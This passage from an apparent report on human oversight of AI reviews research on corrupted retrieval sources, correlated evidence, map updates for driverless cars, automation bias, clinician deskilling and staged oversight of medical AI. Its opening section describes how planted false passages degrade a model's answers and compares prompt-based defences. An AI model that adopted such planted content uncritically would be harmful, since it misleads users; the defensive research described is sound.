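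*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how one false passage affects a single model's accuracy. When the passage was relevant to the question, accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages, true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. The style of the false passage made little difference.

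*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes defences at several stages. The owner of a document store can control and record where its contents come from, filter retrieved passages before the model reads them, limit how much a malicious passage can influence the answer, and restrict which documents each user can retrieve.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared several defences that need only a change of prompt. They gave 2,250 questions with corrupted documents to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

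| What the model did | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Answered without any document | 44.7% |
| Used the document in the ordinary way | 63.0% |
| Was told to filter out implausible claims | 66.3% |
| Was told to override the document where it conflicted with established facts | 73.5% |
| Wrote out the document's answer and its own, then found the claim on which they differed | 78.1% |

Ignoring the documents would have been the worst policy, presumably because a passage with one false detail still contained useful facts. The step-by-step comparison did best when the corruption was a swapped name or a contradiction. It had no clear advantage when the corruption was a changed date, the kind of error an out-of-date handbook contains. On three Claude models, it beat ordinary use of the documents by only 2 to 5 points. Gemini had also written the corruptions, so its own results may not be typical.

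### Sources that copy one another

A second source is useful only if it might be right when the first is wrong. If the assistant finds five websites that give the same deadline for claiming against a courier, but four of them copied the fifth, the four copies add no evidence that the deadline is correct.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for cases in between. Let k be the number of sources and ρ the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if the sources always err together. If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large on average, the k sources are worth

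k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Five sources with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.8 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.8 are worth only 1.2. At 0.8, even a thousand sources would be worth no more than 1.25.

A common remedy for double counting is to count each family of related sources once, but this can discard real evidence. In one test, two sources each issued three reports whose errors were independent. In all 744 cases, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the answer that follows from using only the first report from each source, which avoids double counting but ignores the other four reports.

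Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same page. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) used three models from different companies, chosen so that their training overlapped as little as possible. Their errors were still not independent, because all three read the same retrieved text. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model is more likely to adopt a false answer that it already found plausible. Tests that plant an arbitrary wrong answer can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

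When sources openly disagree, a model has reason to be less certain. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that a quarter of open-domain questions turn up contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. It also cites a finding that leading models often ignore the contradiction and answer too confidently.

### Maps and live road data

A driverless vehicle has to resolve the same conflict between a stored source and its own evidence while driving at speed. Many carry a high-definition map, which *Diff-Net* (2021) describes as a detailed record of lanes, crosswalks, traffic lights and intersections, including how the lanes connect. The map can show a junction before the vehicle's sensors detect it, which traffic light governs the vehicle's lane, and where a lane runs when snow covers the paint.

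An autonomous vehicle's map becomes outdated when the road changes. For *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) searched thousands of hours of recordings, made by a fleet of autonomous vehicles over more than nine months, for places where this had happened. In one, workers had removed the old lane markings and painted new ones. To detect such a change, a vehicle works out its exact position, draws the map of that spot from the camera's viewpoint, and compares the drawing with the camera image. Because real changes are rare, Lambert and Hays trained their detector largely on artificial ones, which they made by editing the map, and found that it also worked on real changes.

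Comparing the camera picture with the map can show changes that aren't real, for example when the vehicle misjudges its position or a lorry hides a sign. A simpler method first identifies objects in the picture and then checks them against the map, but any object it misidentifies can look like a change to the road. *Diff-Net* tries to avoid this by comparing the map and the picture directly.

Because roads rarely change, even a good change detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one stretch of road in a thousand has changed, and a detector catches 90 per cent of changes but wrongly flags 1 per cent of unchanged stretches. In 100,000 stretches, it will flag 90 real changes and 999 false ones. If the operator acts only when a second vehicle flags the same stretch, and the two vehicles' errors are independent, 81 real changes and about 10 false ones remain. But if a parked lorry causes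 the false alarm and stays there all day, both vehicles will make the same mistake, as two websites repeat the same error when one has copied the other.

According to *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024), a vehicle that detects a change can send it, with a confidence score, to a central server, or share it directly with other vehicles. The overview says that one pass by a single vehicle is not enough to show fully what has changed. Detecting a change is easier than redrawing the map. *SceneEdited* (2025) notes that a detector may mark only a rough area, without the exact shape of what is now there, and that few tools exist for updating a map's three-dimensional layer.

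Confirming a map change takes longer on streets that a fleet rarely uses. If an operator waits for three vehicles to report the same change, it can confirm the change within half an hour on a street that its fleet uses every ten minutes. On a street that the fleet uses twice a week, confirmation will take more than a week, and vehicles will keep arriving with the old map until then.

An outdated map is still useful because most of it is still accurate. *Mind the map!* (2023) studies how a system that draws its own map from sensor data could start from an old one that its owner updates only every few years to save money. To imitate an old map, the researchers took an accurate one, deleted half of the pedestrian crossings and lane dividers, added some crossings that did not exist, and slightly distorted the whole map.

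A vehicle can use an old map safely as long as it relies on its sensors wherever the two disagree. This is easy when the map shows a crossing that no longer exists, but harder when the sensor data is ambiguous, as in a construction zone where the old lane markings are still visible beside the temporary ones. The vehicle may then have to slow down, ask for remote assistance or stop.

Road closures, and power cuts that put traffic lights out, can happen too quickly for a stored map to include them. Vehicles need a live connection to learn of these before reaching them, as with Waymo's update to give its vehicles information about power outages. A vehicle that loses its connection can still drive using its onboard map and sensors, but it cannot receive notice of new closures, report changes or ask a person for help.

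A vehicle may mistake a lack of updates for open roads, because a list of closures looks the same when every road is open as when nothing has arrived for twenty minutes. A time stamp on each update lets the vehicle tell these cases apart. When the data is old, it can treat road conditions as unknown and choose a route on which a surprise closure would do less harm.

### A source compared with a person

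The formula for a fallible helper implies that a very cheap source is worth consulting even if it is only slightly more likely to be right than the system. If a search costs the shop 1p and a wrong decision costs £20, searching is worthwhile whenever the document is more likely to be right than the assistant by at least 0.05 percentage points. Asking the supervisor costs £5, so the supervisor must be more likely to be right by at least 25 percentage points. A document store can also serve a thousand assistants at once, so they don't have to queue as they would for the supervisor.

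As with the supervisor, the source's chance of being right about the case in hand matters more than its overall accuracy. The handbook may be correct on 99 per cent of ordinary claims but have nothing on hospital stays. A search engine will still return the closest passages it has, and the top result may look much the same whether or not it answers the question.

Searching a source also won't show the assistant that it is asking the wrong question. Suppose a neighbour took in the customer's lamps and gave them to her a week later. If the assistant searches for exceptions to the thirty-day limit, it will get passages about exceptions. A supervisor who reads the case might ask when the customer received the parcel, and find that she is within the limit and needs no exception.

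The model that reads the source can sometimes correct a mistaken question, which is part of the supervisor's job. In the 2024 legal study, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected questions that rested on a mistaken view of the law. In the later test by Vals AI, one question accidentally directed participants to the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and answered under the right law.

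## Experiments on the people who take over

Even a well-timed question helps only if the person asked can answer it well. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge used examples from process plants and aircraft to argue that automation itself makes a good answer less likely. Researchers have since tested most steps of her argument on drivers, doctors and volunteers.

### The argument, premise by premise

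- The operator keeps the work that designers could not automate, including the abnormal situations.
- Attention lapses when little happens. Even highly motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour.
- An operator who has not been controlling the process lacks a current picture of it, and building one takes time.
- The operator cannot easily check the machine's decisions, because the company installed the machine for being better at them.
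- Skills and knowledge fade without use, so an expert who only watches gradually becomes a novice.

People usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary operation, but they now have less. As automation improves, they take over less often and get even less practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful systems might need the largest investment in training.

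The premise about watching a quiet display applies to a driver supervising a self-driving car, but less to the online shop's supervisor, who does other work until a claim arrives. The other premises apply to both.

### The cases that remain

An experiment with wildlife photographs shows how hard the cases left to people can be. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Most of these pictures contain no animal. An AI system sorted them into empty and occupied, and deferred to people on the 1 per cent where it was least reliable. The researchers estimated that this would cut the human work on a month's pictures from about 302 hours to 3.

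Individual volunteers had labelled pictures from the collection with about 96 per cent accuracy. When 198 people labelled 80 of the deferred pictures with no message about the AI, they were right only 58.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This slightly exaggerates the drop, because Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 pictures so that the AI was wrong on half of them, whereas it was wrong on about 42 per cent of all the pictures it deferred. Even so, anyone who had used the volunteers' overall accuracy to decide when the AI should defer would have badly overestimated how accurate people would be on the deferred pictures.

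A changed mix of cases may also shift a person's standards. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that this could happen when AI sorts mammograms by risk. A radiologist's pile then contains more cancers than usual, and she may unknowingly change the point at which she calls a scan suspicious. The standards of a supervisor who sees only doubtful claims could shift in the same way.

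### Attention, and the time it takes to return

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the premise about awareness in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, they were slower to decide for themselves, and this slowness was associated with poor awareness of the situation. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the change from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

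A possible remedy is to have the person and the machine share a task instead of giving all of it to one of them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate levels of automation. The shop's supervisor might decide a few ordinary claims each day, so that she knows the current policy and the usual excuses before a difficult claim reaches her.

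Studies of drivers have measured the delay. In a conditionally automated car, the driver may read or watch a film but must take back control when the car signals. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these transitions and defines takeover time as the interval between the signal and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It summarises a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and others, in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

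That range understates how much people differ. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each takeover time in the meta-analysis is a mean, so a very slow driver's time is hidden in the group's average. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) says that most research on takeovers still reports only means.

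In one study in the review by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who were reading when the takeover request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a bell curve, about one driver in forty would need more than 7.9 seconds. The true share is probably higher, because takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car travels 83 metres in 2.72 seconds, the overall average, and about 240 metres in 7.9 seconds.

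Traffic can affect takeover time more than what the driver was doing. In another of the studies, heavy traffic raised young drivers' average takeover time from 2.58 to 3.52 seconds, while a phone conversation in light traffic raised it only to 2.76. Manufacturers' figures for 1,143 takeovers in real cars gave a much lower average, 1.14 seconds, so simulator results may not apply to real driving.

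Drivers given very little warning take over faster but tend to overreact. More warning improves their driving up to a point, after which extra seconds add little. Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer, an approach they call promising but in need of further study.

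Bainbridge advised against making a person race to take over from a failing machine, where that can be avoided. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop by itself. If a failure develops within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, the plant should not be built. The shop's assistant has an easier problem, because a refund can wait until the supervisor has read the file.

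### Judgement when the machine has already answered

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who assigned mammograms to categories on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

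| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied all 40 suggestions would have scored 70 per cent, because 28 of them were right. By the figures in the table, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62 per cent overall, about 8 points worse than copying, and the very experienced scored about 71 per cent, only about one point better.

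These numbers don't predict what happens in a clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, real systems err far less often, and no patient's care was at stake. The radiologists also had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, with and without an AI system's marks. On scans where the AI had marked a nonexistent aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63.3 per cent of readings without the marks and 23.3 per cent with them. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60.0 to 46.7 per cent, and for very experienced readers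 it stayed at 63.3. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results support the mammography finding for novices and suggest that long experience can sometimes protect a reader completely.

An AI system can also mislead people by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent to 39 per cent with the prompts. A system that escalates only some cases has a similar weakness, because people may assume the others are fine.

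In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether it was credited to an AI system or to a human expert.

Training has not removed the effect. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the effect somewhat. In an article from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggests showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment did not test these proposals.

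Planting test cases among the real ones can measure a supervisor's error rate. It might also keep the supervisor alert, though the mammography experiment did not test that. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the machine's failure rate would make operators distrust it. A company could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some cases are tests and revealing the answers afterwards. The answers would also give reviewers the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for learning.

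Reviewing fewer cases may also help. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Her half-hour limit is a reason to rotate people who watch quiet screens, but it is less useful for estimating how many claims a supervisor can judge in a day. The fatigue models described earlier relied mainly on simulated experts, so a company would have to find its own limit by tracking accuracy on planted cases as the day goes on.

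### Does skill fade?

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the system on some days and not on others.

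The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after the introduction of AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and doctors in a hurry could find fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand fell the most, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period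 ends. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

The detection rate with the AI on was 25.3 per cent, still below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before they had it. The AI may have made up for only part of a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, thinks differences between the patients probably remained after the adjustment. Zhou adds that detection was low throughout compared with the American target of 35 per cent.

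A later trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
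|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' rise while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a modest loss.

The two studies also addressed different questions. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary. If so, it would matter most during an outage, when people who normally have AI must suddenly work without it.

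Neither study fully tests Bainbridge's premise, because her operators stopped controlling the plant, while these doctors still performed every examination by hand. She recommended that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. The Polish doctors did nearly half their later examinations without AI. If the AI caused their decline, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

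### What the person is told

Bondi and colleagues tested whether the message sent with a deferred case affects the person's answer. Each participant saw 80 wildlife pictures, 20 with each of four messages.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from averages the researchers report.) People did best when they knew that the AI had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues think that participants who knew of the deferral expected a difficult picture and so concentrated harder. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure how long people looked.

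The harm from showing the prediction is better understood. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The AI was right on exactly half of these pictures, so its predictions contained no useful information and the losses outweighed the gains.

This happened because people and the AI found the same pictures difficult. When the AI was right, about 70 per cent of people already agreed with it, so there were few left to persuade. When it was wrong, people were nearly evenly split and easier to sway. They followed the AI more often when they were unsure of their own answer. An AI system that defers when it is unsure will therefore tend to consult people on the cases where its opinion influences them most, even though it is least useful there.

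The wording of a question can have the same effect. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "This claim is four days late, so I plan to refuse it. Is that all right?" The supervisor has been given an answer and a reason for it, and can simply agree. If the assistant instead writes, "The parcel came 34 days ago and the customer was in hospital until yesterday. What should we do?", she has to decide for herself and is more likely to wonder whether the deadline should apply.

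Participants who saw both the deferral and the prediction did worse than those who saw only the deferral. This conflicts with part of the handover list in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, which includes a proposed next step. Labelling the proposal as a suggestion may not be enough to avoid the problem. The assistant could instead send the supervisor the facts, record her decision, and then show her its proposal. That takes her longer, but she can still check the proposal for anything she missed.

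Some direct evidence supports asking people to judge first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which Bondi and colleagues cite, found that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance on AI. These designs make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for example by having them make their own decision before they see it.

Bondi and colleagues do not expect their exact pattern to hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who worked with the Serengeti pictures also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the effects of the messages combined differently for them. If an AI system is more accurate than its helper even on deferred cases, hiding its prediction would deprive the helper of useful information.

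### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expressed each result as a fraction of the typical spread in scores, to put different tasks on one scale. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 higher on this scale than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

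When the person was the stronger partner, the combination of person and AI beat both working alone by 0.46 on average, but when the AI was stronger, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the AI. Bainbridge made the same point about people checking a machine that is better at the task than they are.

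Sánchez describes a trial with 50 doctors that fits the same pattern. On written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Combining people and AI reduced performance on tasks with a fixed set of options. Creative tasks such as writing showed a gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most escalated questions have a fixed set of options, since the supervisor has to approve or refuse.

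Newer AI has not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

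The update differs in two ways. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in 2024, but in the newer studies people gained more from AI that explained itself, which gives some support to one of Dratsch's proposals. People and AI also did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Neither finding proves cause and effect, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

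In most of these experiments, a person reviewed the AI's suggestion on every case, so they did not test escalation, which is one way of dividing the work between them. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive, at 0.22, but with so few experiments it could easily have been due to chance.

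## Clinical studies: sending uncertain cases to doctors

Breast screening is a good setting for testing whether an AI system should keep the cases it is sure about and pass the rest to doctors. Doctors in a screening programme read thousands of scans, most of them normal, and usually find out later which women had cancer. Most studies of this kind are retrospective, meaning they take old cases and combine decisions that the AI and the doctors made separately. Simulations use real clinicians but replace patients with actors or written cases. Only a prospective study, which follows patients as they arrive, can show how doctors behave once the AI has changed which cases reach them.

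### Reading alone only when confident

*AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom et al., 2025) used past scans from the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every mammogram. An AI model gave each scan a probability of cancer and a measure of its own uncertainty. The study used the model's decision to clear the woman or recall her for more tests when the model was certain, and the radiologists' decision otherwise.

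The team tested eight measures of uncertainty, according to HealthDay's *AI Mammography Interpretation Model With Uncertainty Quantifications Can Reduce Radiologist Workload* (2025). The best was the entropy of the model's average cancer score for the most suspicious region of the scan. For a score p, entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty measure is 1 when the score is 50 per cent, 0.47 when it is 10 or 90 per cent, and 0.08 when it is 1 or 99 per cent, so the model counts as certain when its score is near 0 or 100 per cent. This is a form of the reject option that Chow analysed in 1970, with a cutoff at each end of the scale.

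The researchers chose the cutoff on one group of scans and tested it on another. The model decided 38 per cent of cases alone and left 62 per cent to the radiologists. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, says this cut radiologists' workload by 38 per cent without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. A news report with the same title gives those rates as 23.7 recalls and 6.6 cancers found per 1,000 scans.

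The uncertainty measure separated easier scans from harder ones. Given one scan with cancer and one without, the model gave the scan with cancer the higher score 96 per cent of the time among scans it was certain about, and 87 per cent of the time among the others. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the model came close to the accuracy of two radiologists on the scans it was certain about.

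This retrospective study leaves several doubts. Its 41,469 scans included only 366 known cancers, and only some of those were in the test group, so it might not have detected a small rise in missed cancers. When the model would have recalled a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, nobody did a biopsy at the time to find out whether she had cancer. The radiologists also read the usual mixture of scans, whereas in a live programme they would read only those on which the model was uncertain, and their standards might shift.

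Verboom and colleagues, quoted in AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications*, suggest a more cautious version in which the AI would decide alone only when it was certain that the risk was low. Radiologists would read all other scans, so no woman would be recalled based on the AI's decision alone. Verboom also told AJMC (2025) that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each scan.

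Verboom told Allegretto in an interview for *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that the radiologists made more mistakes on the scans where the AI was less certain. The AI's uncertainty alone therefore doesn't show that a radiologist should decide.

### Comparing the AI with the clinician

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, takes clinicians' mistakes into account. It trains on the AI's score for each past case, the clinicians' decision, and whether the patient had the disease, and it doesn't need the medical images. From these data it learns the range of scores in which clinicians were more often right than the AI, and it sends new cases in that range to a clinician.

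Suppose the AI correctly reads 75 per cent of scans with scores between 0.4 and 0.5, and radiologists correctly read 70 per cent of them. Verboom's rule would send those scans to the radiologists because the AI is unsure, but CoDoC would leave them with the AI, as the formula for a fallible expert recommends.

On data from a British screening programme, CoDoC produced 25 per cent fewer false positives than the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan and an arbitrator settles disagreements. It missed the same share of cancers and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. These results don't show that CoDoC is better than Verboom's rule, because the two studies used different AI models and patients, and Verboom's team aimed to match the existing results, not improve on them.

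The CoDoC test was also retrospective, and Google DeepMind describes the medical setting as hypothetical. A rule learned from clinicians' past decisions may go out of date. If radiologists lose skill, or do worse when given many difficult scans, they will outperform the AI on fewer cases, but CoDoC will keep sending them the same kinds of cases until someone retrains it.

Prospective research since then has mostly tested simpler arrangements. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports a Swedish study in which AI with one radiologist, and AI alone, did about as well as two radiologists. Replacing one of the two radiologists with AI also reduced false positives. In MASAI, another Swedish trial, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan. These studies are stronger evidence that AI can take over some of the reading in a working clinic,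 but neither decided who should handle each case by comparing the AI with the clinician.

### A doctor who reviews every case

Google's AMIE interviews patients by text chat. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that takes the patient's history but leaves all individual advice to a doctor, so it hands over every case, however confident it is.

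The AI first asks about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines. It then draws up a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions that could tell them apart. At the end, it summarises what it has learned and asks the patient to correct any errors. A separate program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites it if it contains a diagnosis or a recommendation.

The doctor receives the full transcript, a draft message to the patient, and a four-part note covering what the patient reported, any measurements or test results, the likely diagnoses with reasons, and a plan. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. This happens after the chat has ended, so nobody has to be on call during it.

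The study used actors to simulate patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor repeated the scenario with the AI, with a doctor who had only a few years of independent practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to withhold advice and write a note. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and a separate panel of doctors rated the results.

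| Result, as a share of scenarios | AI | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Panel rated the overall result favourably after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
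| Reviewing doctor's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

(An automated grader, not the panel, judged whether the first diagnosis was correct.)

The AI gathered better information and wrote better notes than the clinicians, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The clinicians had no training in this kind of text consultation, and doctors don't normally hold back their opinion while taking a history. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

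The last row of the table is the most direct measure of whether the review helped. The doctors' edits improved the AI's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The panel found no statistically significant improvement from editing across the quality measures. Many edits shortened the notes, for example by cutting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the panel may have marked shorter notes down even though a busy doctor would prefer them.

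The reviewers did catch some serious problems. In one scenario, the AI missed that the patient had pain in the upper right abdomen and treated the supposed absence of pain there as evidence against gallbladder inflammation. Such errors appeared in 12.5 per cent of the AI's notes, slightly less often than in the clinicians'. Vedadi and colleagues found that the reviewing doctors consistently corrected them. A doctor needs the transcript to catch this kind of error, because the note alone reads as though the patient had no pain.

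Reviewing a case took about 60 per cent as long as a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The doctors found the work demanding, partly because the AI's notes were long. A health service could save some of its doctors' time this way, but far less than if the AI itself decided the cases it was sure about.

### Loosening the checks in stages

A pilot in Utah will show what happens as doctors check an AI system's prescriptions less. It began in October 2026 and lets a system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults without an office visit. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from approved courses of topical treatment, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

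| Stage | What doctors do | What this can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it | An unsuitable treatment, before anyone uses it | Facts missing from the scan and questionnaire |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review every case afterwards | The same mistakes, and patterns across many patients | Harm that occurs before the review |
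| Later patients | Review a sample | Frequent mistakes | Most individual mistakes, and many rare ones |

Accounts differ on how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and a 10 per cent sample each month in the third. It also reports that two doctors independently approve each prescription in the first stage, and that a doctor also reviews every third-stage case with an escalation or a side effect.

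The difference affects how quickly a doctor would catch a mistake. If the AI mistook another skin condition for acne, a doctor reviewing cases daily could correct the prescription before the patient had used much of the cream. A weekly review might come after several days of treatment. In the third stage, the mistake could go unnoticed unless the patient complained or the case happened to be in the sample.

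If the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five are wrong, a random 10 per cent sample has only about a 41 per cent chance of including any of them. Reviewing all reported side effects helps catch mistakes that cause a reaction, but not a cream that does nothing. A sample of prescriptions also leaves out patients the AI wrongly refused to treat.

To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet targets that include 95 per cent agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. The adverse-event target is weaker than it sounds, because if 3 per cent of patients suffered a serious event, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100. By the same reasoning, seeing none among 500 patients would rule out only rates above about 0.6 per cent. Serious harm from a cream for mild acne is presumably much rarer than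 that, so this many patients is enough to show that the system isn't grossly unsafe but too few to measure its risk precisely.

Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations in real cases. But if a doctor approves a wrong prescription because of automation bias, the mistake counts as agreement. The figure would mean more if doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and if someone later checked whether the patients' skin had improved.

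The pilot is prospective and involves real patients, which makes it more realistic than the AMIE study. But the stages that the company describes include no comparison group, so the pilot can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with a dermatologist. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says that the state's permission is not an endorsement, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

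An earlier pilot in Utah shows that the first stage can last a while. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors were to review the first 250 patients, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months in, a practitioner still had to authorise every request. The company had rated each disagreement between the AI and the clinicians as a minor-to-moderate risk at most. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

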